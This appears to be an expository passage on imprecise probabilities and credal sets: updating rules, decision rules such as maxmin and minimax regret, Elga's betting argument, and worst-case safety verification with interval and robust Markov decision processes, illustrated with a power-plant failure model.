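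For learning to be possible, the constraint on α and β has to limit their total, α + β. Vallinder suggests that it is enough if neither is more than m times the other, for some fixed m. But this limits only the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails, and the stubborn prior satisfies it with m = 3.

Any such constraint is awkward for philosophers who adopt credal sets to avoid going beyond their evidence. Vallinder argues that someone with no evidence would have to start with maximally wide intervals for almost every proposition, so inertia would affect far more than beliefs about coins. He concludes that the choice of initial set must be partly subjective. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, takes the failure of learning as one reason to reject the interval [0, 1] as a response to having no evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, claims that a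 large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem. Walley, by contrast, thought it natural that a completely uninformative prior set should yield uninformative conclusions, and noted that only slightly narrower sets can yield reasonable ones.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's own remedy, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes the total number of imagined observations at a constant s and leaves open how they divide among the outcomes. Dirichlet distributions extend beta distributions to more than two outcomes. If an outcome has occurred y times in n observations, its probability on the next one has the bounds

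P_low = y / (n + s)

P_up = (y + s) / (n + s)

The lower bound assumes that none of the imagined observations had this outcome, and the upper bound assumes that all of them did. With no data the interval is [0, 1]. With s = 2 and 4 heads in 10 tosses, it is 4/12 to 6/12, or [0.33, 0.50]. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses it is [0.399, 0.401].

The model depends on regular extension. Before any tosses, the set contains priors that put the probability of heads arbitrarily close to zero, so any sequence containing a head has lower probability zero. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that natural extension would make every conclusion vacuous. The model's bounds for an event depend only on how often it has occurred, which is an attractive feature. If the plant's engineers split Failed into three kinds of failure, the bounds for failure as a whole stay the same, whereas the probability of failure would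 change under a single prior that gives every listed outcome equal weight.

The main objection is that the data do not determine s. Walley favoured values of 1 or 2, and the choice can change how much evidence is needed. Suppose the specification requires an upper probability of failure after repair of at most 6%, and no repair has yet failed. With s = 1 the engineers need 16 successful repairs, since 1/17 is just under 0.06. With s = 2 they need 32. Fixing s also makes a substantive claim about how quickly to learn, and one reason for using sets was to avoid such unsupported claims.

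It is also a mistake to read the interval as a range that probably contains the coin's true bias. The interval's width is s/(n + s), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval is 0.002 wide while the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.015, so the true bias will usually lie outside the interval. The same problem occurs for any s fixed in advance once n is large enough.

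### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another response to inertia is to change the updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal, inspired by work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, to remove distributions that gave the evidence an extremely small probability, but says the details still need working out. One version keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence at least a tenth of the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it.

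Suppose each member of a set is certain of a particular bias, and the set covers every bias from 0 to 1. Conditioning changes none of these members, so after 4 heads in 10 tosses the interval for heads is still [0, 1]. The one-tenth rule narrows it to about [0.13, 0.73]. But the threshold is as arbitrary as s, and an unlucky sample can remove the true distribution. Because removal is permanent, the order of evidence also matters. If the first toss lands heads, the rule removes every bias below 0.1. If the next 19 all land tails, the bias that best fits the 20 tosses, 0.05, is no longer in the set.

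Such rules can also expose an operator to certain loss. For example, suppose there are two models of a pump with a warning panel. The first gives a green light probability 0.9, and the second gives a red light probability 0.9. Under each model, the pump fails with probability 0.2 if the light that model makes more likely comes on, and with certainty if the other does. The probability of failure is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 under both models. If the operator keeps only the model that better predicted the light, this probability drops to 0.2 whichever light comes on. An operator who trades at these odds will pay $28 for a ticket that pays $100 on failure, then sell it for $20, losing $8 in every case. If the operator instead keeps both models and conditions each on the light, the probability of failure becomes the interval [0.2, 1], which gives no reason to sell for $20.

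Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, argue that choosing an updating rule amounts to assuming how the missing information arose, and that dilation and sure loss can result. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) attaches confidences at several levels, so that dilation can persist at lower levels while the highest level effectively avoids it. This solution requires more than a plain credal set and relies partly on a conjecture.

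### When an agent abandons its own plan

Member-by-member updating causes a different problem for an agent that ranks its options by lower expectation. In the earlier example of the fair coin X and the coin Y of unknown bias, suppose the agent will learn whether the coins match and can then pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if X landed heads.

Before the report, the agent compares its possible plans.

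| Plan | Lower expected profit before the report |
|---|---|
| Buy whatever the report | $10 |
| Buy only if the coins match | −$20 |
| Buy only if they differ | −$20 |
| Never buy | $0 |

The best initial plan is to buy the ticket regardless of the report, because X is fair and the ticket is worth $50 under every distribution in the set. But after either report, the probability of heads is [0, 1]. The lowest expected profit from buying, across the set, is now −$40, so the agent refuses. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent abandons its plan after either report even though it knew in advance what the possible reports were.

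The agent would even pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the report, because without the report it would buy the ticket. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note the conflict with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition that rules out such reversals in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). Fix in advance the order in which the agent will learn things. Take the probabilities of the possible reports from any member of the set and, for each report, take the conditional distribution from any member, possibly a different one each time. The condition, called rectangularity, requires every distribution assembled in this way to belong to the set already. Provided that every report has positive probability under every member, it follows that

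E_low(f) = E_low(E_low(f | report))

The agent can then work backwards from the last decision, taking the worst case at each step, and get the same values as if it took one worst case over the whole problem. A plan that is best at the start therefore remains best after every report. Robust MDPs use a similar condition to compute worst-case values state by state.

The two-coin set fails the condition. For the $100 ticket, the left side of the equation is $50 and the right side is $0. The probabilities of heads after a match and after a mismatch are q and 1 − q, which add up to one, but combining distributions freely allows both to be zero. Adding the missing distributions would make the agent consistent, because it would then refuse the ticket from the start. But it would also widen the initial probability of heads on X from 1/2 to [0, 1], so the agent would lose the knowledge that the coin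 is fair. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on a generalisation of credal sets, instead changes the update so that it depends on what the agent's plan would have earned had the evidence been different.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent learns first. If the agent sees how Y landed before deciding, instead of hearing whether the coins match, the same two-coin set is rectangular. Every member gives X a probability of 1/2 after either result, and the agent buys the ticket as planned.

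## Deciding by the worst case

### Four decision rules

The agent in the two-coin example ranked its options by lower expectation, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. Suppose option f gives outcome f(x) in state x, and u measures how much the agent values each outcome. For a credal set K, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

min over p in K of Σ p(x) u(f(x))

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives this formula from conditions on preferences. Most of the conditions are standard, such as transitivity, but two are special to the theory. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference between them. Standard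 expected utility theory extends this to mixing with any third option, which rules out Ellsberg's preferences. Someone with those preferences prefers a ticket on red to a ticket on blue, but mixing each with a ticket on yellow reverses the preference, because yellow hedges blue but not red. Anyone who satisfies the conditions chooses by the formula with some closed convex set K, which is unique unless they are indifferent between all options.

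Three other rules use the same kind of set. E-admissibility, the rule in Levi's theory, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member of K. Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every member. Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with the best one available. An option's regret under a member of K is the amount by which its expected value falls short of the best option's, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. (Infra-Bayesianism uses "regret" differently, for a shortfall from the best value an agent could have guaranteed.)

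Suppose the plant's operator must choose a maintenance plan without knowing whether a new valve has a flaw. The engineers put the probability of a flaw between 0.25 and 0.75. The amounts below are savings in millions of dollars.

| Plan | If flawed | If sound | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overhaul | 15 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Partial overhaul | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
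| Fixed-price contract | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Slight rise in output | −1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 9.75 |
| Large rise in output | −3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The four rules give four different answers.

| Rule | Plans selected |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | Fixed-price contract |
| Minimax regret | Partial overhaul |
| E-admissibility | Full overhaul, large rise |
| Maximality | All except the slight rise |

The full overhaul is best if the probability of a flaw is above 0.4375, and the large rise is best if it is below, so only these two are E-admissible. The contract and the partial overhaul are still maximal because no single option beats either of them at every probability the engineers allow. The slight rise is not maximal because the contract is worth more across that whole range.

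Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a reason to doubt options that are maximal but not E-admissible. In his example, a lottery between two other options beats such an option under every distribution in the set. A lottery also beats the contract in this way. An operator who picks the full overhaul with probability 0.4 and the large rise with probability 0.6 expects to save $4.2 million if the valve is flawed and $3.4 million if it is sound, both more than the contract's $3 million. If lotteries are allowed, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options. Maxmin would also favour a lottery, provided that the probability of a flaw cannot depend on the lottery's outcome.

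A different weakness of minimax regret is that removing an option it did not select can change its choice. If the large rise in output is removed as an option, the full overhaul's largest regret falls from 6 to 3 while the partial overhaul's stays at 4, so the rule switches to the full overhaul.

The rules agree more as evidence accumulates. If tests showed that the probability of a flaw was at least 0.5, all four rules would select the full overhaul. Until then, comparing options under every probability in the set may give no ranking, whereas maxmin always ranks them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines these two approaches in one model. It calls a choice of f over g objectively rational if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if f's minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's.

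### The case for checking every member

Someone verifying a safety claim has a narrower question than the operator, namely whether a given policy keeps the probability of failure within a limit. The argument for answering it by the worst case has three premises:

1. The true distribution is in the credal set.
2. The specification is a limit on harm under the true distribution.
3. Nothing justifies giving some members of the set more weight than others.

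The conclusion is that the limit must hold for every member of the credal set. The first two premises show that this is sufficient for safety, because a limit that holds for every member holds for the true one. The third premise is needed to show that it is also necessary. Without that premise, someone could certify a policy by arguing that the members violating the limit are improbable.

**Premise 1** is a claim about the world, so no proof about the model can establish it. It also assumes that a true distribution exists, which some Bayesians deny. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) quotes de Finetti's remark that probabilities do not exist. It also cites the mathematician Émile Borel's milder view that an event's probability is the one on which the best-informed people agree. For the plant, an engineer can read the true probability of failure as the long-run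 frequency of failure in similar runs.

If engineers build the set from data, it contains the true distribution only with some level of confidence. Suppose their method produces a set containing the true distribution at least 95% of the time, and they prove that the chance of failure is at most 6% under every distribution in the set. The overall chance of failure could still be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107, because the system might fail every time the set misses the true distribution.

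**Premise 2** fits many safety requirements, but a limit on harm ignores benefits. For example, a plant that never runs meets any limit on failures. If several policies meet the limit, the operator still has to choose among them, and could reasonably use expected savings or regret. If no policy meets it, maxmin still ranks one first, but that ranking does not make the policy safe enough to certify.

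Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies to each system or to the whole group. Suppose a company builds 1,000 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a flaw that raises its failure rate from 0.5% to 8%. About 2% of runs across the fleet will fail, which meets a 6% limit for the fleet, but around 200 plants will have an 8% failure rate, which exceeds a 6% limit for individual plants. If the flaw is in the shared design instead, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 plants exceed the limit.

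**Premise 3** is often only partly true. Records of similar designs might justify putting the probability of a flaw between 10% and 30%, even if they don't support an exact figure. The average failure rate is then between 1.25% and 2.75%. A verifier who ignored the records would lose information about how likely the plant is to exceed the limit. But the 8% rate would still be possible, so the records could support only the weaker conclusion that the plant meets the limit with at least 70% probability. Whether that is acceptable depends on the specification.

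### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never need a credal set, because no acceptable rule connects such sets to action. He considers someone whose probability for a proposition H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The person cares only about money and knows that two bets will be offered in quick succession, with no new evidence about H in between.

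| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so Elga concludes that refusing both is irrational. Someone with a single probability p for H never has reason to refuse both, because bet A is unfavourable only if p is above 0.6, and bet B only if p is below 0.4. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lower expectation refuses both, because bet A is worth −$5 at worst and bet B −$7.50.

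Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. One is to bet by the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, but anyone who thinks the evidence cannot support a precise probability should be just as suspicious of a precise price. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that bet B becomes attractive. Elga objects that this changes a person's opinion without any evidence. By the same principle, someone who chose to wear a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain.

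The remaining repairs require the person to follow a plan, or prohibit refusing bet A and then bet B. Elga objects that someone who has refused bet A faces exactly the same possible gains and losses from bet B as someone who was never offered bet A. If the person who was never offered bet A may refuse bet B, Elga sees no reason why the person who refused bet A may not.

Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational, and held that a person has no obligation to use the same distribution for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has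 not established his case.

A more direct answer for maxmin is to look ahead and count the bets already held. For someone who holds bet A, refusing bet B is worth −$5 at worst, while accepting it guarantees $5, so they will accept it. Knowing this at the start, they compare a certain $5 from accepting bet A with $0 from refusing it, since after refusing bet A they would refuse bet B too. They therefore accept both. This also avoids Elga's objection to plans, because anyone who refused bet A could still refuse bet B, just like someone offered only bet B.

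Looking ahead does not solve every problem. Under E-admissibility, someone holding bet A may either accept or decline bet B, so looking ahead does not by itself rule out refusing both. Even under maxmin, the agent in the two-coin example looked ahead and was willing to pay to avoid free information.

The argument has limited force against worst-case verification. Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and he allows that the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability function. A verifier who cannot tell which of these is correct can still check that a limit holds under all of them. The bets do give a verifier a reason to assess a whole policy, as in a proof about an MDP, because assessing each action separately would miss cases where one action offsets the risk of another.

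### Ambiguity aversion and decisions over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a similar criticism in economics. They argue that anyone who regards Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision.

Their example uses Ellsberg's urn and a $10 prize. Before the draw, a person can pay a fee so that a yellow marble wins the prize. The person then learns whether the marble is yellow and, if it is not, bets on red or blue. The table gives the lower expectation of each plan, judged before the draw.

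| Plan | Fee of $3 | Fee of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, bet on blue | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, bet on red | $0.33 | −$0.67 |
| Pay, bet on blue | $3.67 | $2.67 |

The best plan is to pay and bet on blue if the fee is $3, but to save the money and bet on red if it is $4. So if the marble is not yellow, a person who sticks to the plan chooses blue in one case and red in the other, even though the fee is already settled and does not affect which colour is more likely.

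A person who updates the set and decides again can do worse. Suppose they can bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose later between that bet and "blue or yellow". They pay the fee, intending to choose "blue or yellow". When they learn that the marble is not yellow, red has a lower probability of 1/3 and blue a lower probability of 0, so they switch to red. They have then paid a fee for a bet they could have had for free.

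In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. For example, a person who refuses free information gives up something of value to stay committed to a plan. Economists can also consider only cases where the set is rectangular and such reversals cannot occur. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover the other cases.

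The problem is smaller for a safety proof if the designer fixes the policy in advance and the proof covers that policy from start to finish. The limit then holds even if the policy would no longer look best to someone who updated along the way. If the system recalculates its worst case while running, the proof must cover the actions it will actually take, including any reversals.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to treating caution as a matter of taste, but they accept caution when an opponent can manipulate the odds. Someone buying a used car, for example, should suspect that the seller knows more. A verifier has a similar reason for caution if attackers can influence the system's environment. Even without attackers, the verifier should check every member of the credal set because the specification sets a limit, whether or not anyone dislikes ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also exclude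 minimax regret and theories of incomplete preference from their criticism.

### Dependence on the most extreme member

Another objection is that a worst-case verdict can depend on a single member of the set. Suppose 99 candidate models give a policy a 1% chance of failure and one gives it 7%. Under a 6% limit, the policy is rejected, just as if all 100 models gave 7%. The effect on a choice between policies can be worse. If one policy has a 0.1% chance of failure under 99 models and 7.1% under the last, while another has a 7% chance under all of them, maxmin selects the second policy.

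The extreme model cannot be dismissed just because it is outnumbered, since someone could split one favourable model into 99 slight variants. If the extreme model is a real possibility, the specification gives no reason to ignore it. If it isn't, the modeller should remove it and explain why. Elga describes a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that makes this step explicit. It gives each distribution a degree of reliability and takes the minimum only over those that are reliable enough. The decision then depends on the reliability threshold, which someone still has to justify.

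A verifier can also report how large the credal set can be before the policy exceeds its failure limit. For example, if the estimated probability of failure is 0.02 and the set is an epsilon-contamination, the upper probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.98ε, so the 6% limit holds for ε up to about 0.041. This threshold tells the operator how much error the proof tolerates, which is more useful than a pass or fail for one chosen set. Reporting it does not remove the worst case's bias in comparing policies, so a maxmin ranking can still be unreliable when it depends on a doubtful model.

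### Averaging instead

A Bayesian would assign weights to the members of the credal set and average over them. If the weights are sound and the aim is to minimise expected harm, this is the right calculation, and using maxmin may mean giving up large benefits to guard against something very unlikely.

But an average failure rate can be within a limit that the true rate exceeds. The new plant, which had a 20% chance of a flaw, is an example. Even if that chance were 70%, the plant's average failure rate would be 5.75%, within a 6% limit, although its actual rate would more likely than not be 8%. The average exceeds 6% only when the probability of a flaw is above 73%.

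A Bayesian can avoid this by keeping the full distribution over failure rates and requiring, say, a 95% probability that the true rate is within the limit. Some proposals for AI safety likewise bound harm using only hypotheses that are plausible under a Bayesian posterior. These methods are less conservative than checking every possible model, but they depend on the prior. If the engineers can defend only a range of priors, that range is itself a credal set, this time over the weights, and the 95% requirement should hold for every prior in it.

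### What the guarantee asserts

A worst-case guarantee names a policy π, a model with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions, a set B of bad states and a limit λ. It asserts that

for every P in 𝒫, the probability of reaching B under π and P is at most λ

The same policy has to meet the limit for every P, which is much harder to show than that each P has some policy that meets it. Suppose that under one model stopping the plant fails 3% of the time and repairing it fails 9%, while under another model these figures are reversed. Each model has one action that meets a 5% limit, but no policy meets the limit under both models if the controller cannot find out which is true before acting. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin gives a 6% failure rate under each model, and any other policy gives more than 6% under one of them.

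The guarantee limits the probability of failure as measured from the initial state. A plant with a total failure probability below 6% could still have a 15% chance of failing once it has entered Degraded. Limiting that risk too requires a separate limit for Degraded in the specification. A failed check does not show that the plant is dangerous, because the member of the credal set that violates the limit may not be the true one.

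If the true transition function is outside 𝒫, the proof is still valid mathematically but does not bound the actual probability of failure. Bounding it requires a further assumption about how far the true function is from 𝒫. Suppose the true next-state probabilities always differ from those of some member of 𝒫 by at most δ in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. Over n steps, the probability of failure can exceed λ by at most nδ. With δ = 0.001, a 6% limit becomes 7% over 10 steps, 16% over 100 and 100% over 940.

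## Interval and robust Markov decision processes

The engineers' ranges allow infinitely many transition functions, so nobody can check the plant's guarantee by solving a separate MDP for each. A robust MDP makes the calculation finite. It has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single transition function P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions. The plant with the engineers' ranges is an interval MDP, which is a robust MDP where 𝒫 contains every transition function that keeps each probability between a lower and an upper bound.

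### Origins

Interval MDPs first appeared in computer science under the name "bounded-parameter" MDPs. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, defined one as the set of all exact MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within given bounds. They wanted to represent uncertainty about the parameters and to shrink large models. When a modeller merges similar states into one, an interval covers their slightly different transition probabilities. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), describes these models as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters.

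Operations researchers worked with more general sets. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, journal version 2005) allowed any set of distributions for each state and action, and proved when one can still solve the problem step by step. That paper and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) both address sensitivity to estimation errors, and both take their sets from the confidence regions that statisticians attach to estimates. Iyengar notes that Satia and Lave had put bounds on transition probabilities as early as 1973, but without discussing how to choose the bounds. He also criticised a 2002 report by Nilim and El Ghaoui on aircraft routing for stating a worst-case equation without proving that any policy achieves its solution.

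### The game and its equation

A robust MDP is equivalent to a game between the controller and an imagined adversary called nature. In state s the controller picks an action a. Nature sees the action and picks a distribution p from 𝒫(s, a), the set of distributions allowed for that state and action. The next state is then drawn from p. Suilen and colleagues describe how to write this as an ordinary two-player game by adding, for each pair (s, a), a state where nature moves. Nature is only a way of computing a worst case, so including it does not mean assuming that the environment is hostile.

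Let V(s) now be the lowest probability of reaching the bad states B that the controller can guarantee from s. It is 1 in B, and 0 wherever some policy avoids B whatever nature does. For every other state,

V(s) = min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

This is the robust Bellman equation. The inner maximum is the upper expectation of V over the credal set 𝒫(s, a). If the controller is maximising a reward R instead, the two operations swap places:

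V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The guarantee in the previous section concerned whole transition functions, but this equation uses one distribution at a time. An example shows why that can be enough. Suppose the plant's controller always stops in Degraded. Let f be the probability of going straight from Normal to Failed, d the probability of going from Normal to Degraded, and x the probability that the plant fails after a stop. The total probability of failure is f + dx. Since d is never negative, raising x never lowers the total, so nature can set x to its maximum whatever f and d are, and then choose f and d with x fixed.

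This works because the choice of x does not restrict the choice of d. If some common cause made x low whenever d was high, taking the highest value of each would combine values that no single transition function has. Iyengar's proof uses this independence, a form of Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity, at every step. He splits nature's plan into a distribution for the present step and a plan for all later steps. The present distribution does not restrict the later plan, so one can find the worst later plan for each possible next state separately and then choose the present distribution.

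Iyengar also shows that the controller does not need to randomise. Nature sees the action before choosing, so a coin toss between two actions only averages their worst cases. In the earlier example of two models with reversed failure rates, a coin toss helped only because nature had to use the same model for both actions.

### The greedy algorithm and the plant

For intervals, a short procedure solves the inner maximisation. Suilen and colleagues give it for rewards, and for failure probabilities it runs as follows:

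1. Sort the possible next states by V, with the worst (highest) first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound, and call whatever is left of the total probability of 1 the spare probability.
3. Go down the list, raising each state to its upper bound until the spare probability runs out.

The last state to receive extra probability may end up between its bounds. The result is optimal because any other distribution leaves a worse state below its upper bound while a better state is above its lower bound. Moving probability from the better state to the worse would worsen the expected value, or leave it unchanged if the two states have equal values.

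A worst-case distribution can always be found at a corner of the credal set, but the set can have millions of corners. If an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are almost 3.9 million. The greedy algorithm finds the worst corner by sorting 21 numbers instead of searching through them all.

In the plant, the calculation starts from Degraded, where stopping fails with probability at most 0.08 and repairing with probability at most 0.15. The robust choice is therefore to stop, and V(Degraded) = 0.08. In Normal, the three lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 of the probability to distribute.

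| Next state | V | Lower bound | Added | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Degraded | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Safe shutdown | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The worst-case probability of failure is therefore

V(Normal) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.062

The point estimates gave 2.4%, but under the engineers' ranges the best that any policy can guarantee is 6.2%. Stopping, repair and mixtures of the two therefore all fail to guarantee that the plant meets its 6% limit.

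Most of the 6.2% comes from direct failures from Normal, which the controller cannot influence. The guarantee would hold if better data let the engineers lower the upper bound on direct failure from 5% to 4.8%, on degradation from 15% to 12.5%, or on failure after a stop from 8% to 6.6%.

One can also compute an optimistic value by using the allowed transition probabilities most favorable to the controller. For intervals, this only requires sorting the next states in the opposite order. The table compares the two policies.

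| Policy in Degraded | Lowest failure probability | Point estimate | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.16% | 2.48% | 6.20% |
| Repair | 1.04% | 2.40% | 7.25% |

Repair is better under the point estimates and in the best case, but worse in the worst case because its range is wide. The optimistic value of the plant is 1.04%. If it had been above 6%, no policy could have met the limit under any transition function in the set, so narrowing the ranges would not have helped.

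### The same plant with an L1 ball

The worst case over an L1 ball of radius r is even easier to find. It adds r/2 to the probability of the worst next state, or less if that would take the probability above 1. It subtracts the same total from the best next state, then from the second best if the first reaches zero, and so on.

Suppose the engineers replace the ranges for Normal with an L1 ball of radius 0.06 around the estimates, and keep the ranges for Degraded. Nature moves 0.03 of the probability from Safe shutdown to Failed, which gives 0.87 for Safe shutdown, 0.08 for Degraded and 0.05 for Failed. The worst case is 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0564, so the plant passes.

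Both sets allow a 5% chance of direct failure. The intervals also allow the probability of degradation to reach its maximum at the same time, whereas in the ball, a 5% chance of direct failure leaves no room for the probability of degradation to rise too. The verdict on the plant therefore depends on the engineers' judgment of whether both estimates could be far too low at once.

### Models with loops

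The plant never returns to a state it has left, so one backward pass solves the model. Most models, however, contain loops. Suppose that in Degraded the controller can also wait an hour. The plant then fails with probability 0.01 to 0.03, stays in Degraded with probability 0.40 to 0.60, and otherwise shuts down safely. If the controller always waits, the worst-case failure probability v satisfies v = 0.03 + 0.60v, so v = 0.075, which is slightly better than stopping.

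Robust value iteration finds such values in repeated rounds, as for an ordinary MDP, but runs the greedy algorithm inside each round. Starting from zero, it gives Degraded the values 3%, 4.8%, 5.9%, 6.5% and 6.9% in the first five rounds, all underestimates of the 7.5% it converges to. Someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the probability of failure from Degraded is within a 7% limit. Starting from 1 gives 8%, 7.8% and 7.7%, and the value at every round is a valid upper bound.

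Iyengar proves that when rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, each round of iteration multiplies the largest error by at most that factor, so one can tell when to stop. Reachability has no discounting, and iteration from above can get stuck. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the upper estimate stays at 1 while the lower one settles at 0.1. They multiply the upper estimate by a number slightly below 1 in each round and stop once it no longer exceeds the lower one. They report the lower estimate because they are computing the probability of satisfying a specification, so an underestimate errs on the safe side.

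Robust policy iteration computes the worst case of the current policy, switches each state to the action that then has the best worst-case value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Suppose it starts with repair in Degraded, whose worst case is 15%. Stopping scores 8% and waiting scores 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 12%, so the policy switches to stopping. With Degraded now at 8%, waiting scores 7.8%, so the policy switches to waiting. The worst case of always waiting is 7.5%, which neither alternative beats, so the algorithm ends. Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems, though they know of no extensive experiments that confirm this.

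Bahmani and colleagues fix nature's distribution at every state and action instead of fixing the agent's policy. They solve the resulting ordinary MDP by linear programming, update nature's choices with the greedy algorithm, and repeat. This avoids computing nature's best reply to a whole policy, which they say needs a linear program with a variable for every corner of every credal set. On a model with 1,600 states, the values settled after about five rounds. Each round takes more computation than a round of value iteration, and the total running times were similar.

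The equation lets nature pick a different distribution each time the plant returns to Degraded, even if the true probabilities never change. Iyengar proves that this does not change the worst case for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because nature's best response is also to pick the same distribution each time. A controller with memory might do better against fixed probabilities, since it could learn them.

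### Specifications about the order of events

Many safety requirements concern a sequence of events rather than a single bad state. For example, a plant that restarts after each shutdown might need an inspection between any degradation and the next restart. Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that processes the plant's states one by one and stores the information needed to check the requirement.

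Here the automaton needs three states: Clear, Inspection due and Violated. Degradation moves it from Clear to Inspection due, and an inspection moves it back. A restart while an inspection is due moves it to Violated permanently. The verifier builds a product model, in which each state pairs a plant state with an automaton state. The transition intervals come from the plant, because the automaton is deterministic. The worst-case probability of breaking the rule is the worst-case probability of reaching a pair that contains Violated, so the robust Bellman equation applies unchanged. The resulting policy may act differently in the same plant state depending on whether an inspection is due, so the real controller has to track this.

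Nature may also choose different distributions for the same plant state before and after an inspection. If the true probabilities are fixed, the computed bound is still valid but may be too pessimistic.

Some requirements, such as "return to the charging station infinitely often", cannot be settled at any finite time. For an ordinary MDP, the verifier first finds groups of states in which the controller can stay forever while meeting the requirement. It then computes the highest probability of reaching one of these groups.

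### Intervals that include zero

Suppose a controller keeps trying to close a valve, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5. The chance that n attempts all fail is at most 0.99ⁿ, so the valve eventually closes with probability 1, whatever probabilities nature chooses. Changing the lower bound from 0.01 to 0 reduces this guaranteed probability from 1 to 0, because nature can then choose 0 for every attempt.

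If a transition has a lower bound of zero, nature can remove it from the model by setting its probability to zero. Suilen and colleagues exclude this by defining interval MDPs so that every transition with a positive upper bound also has a positive lower bound. Bahmani and colleagues call models with this property stable and all others unstable. The plant is stable, but its worst case would be the same if direct failure had a lower bound of zero, because the worst case already makes that probability high. A lower bound of zero causes difficulty when blocking progress makes the outcome worse for the agent, as it does with the valve.

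In a stable model, whether the controller can meet a requirement with certainty depends only on which transitions exist. The two-stage method for ordinary MDPs therefore still works. The first stage, which determines where the controller can succeed with certainty, can use any one transition function in the set. In the second stage, nature chooses from the set to minimise the probability of success.

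The two-stage method can give the wrong answer in an unstable model. Bahmani and colleagues construct an example with two actions. The first wins with probability 1/3 and loses otherwise. The second lets nature send the controller back to the same state, but if nature does so forever, the controller has met the requirement. Always taking the second action guarantees success with probability at least 2/3. The two-stage method instead maximizes the probability of reaching a state where success is certain. Nature can always prevent the second action from reaching such a state, so the method returns 1/3.

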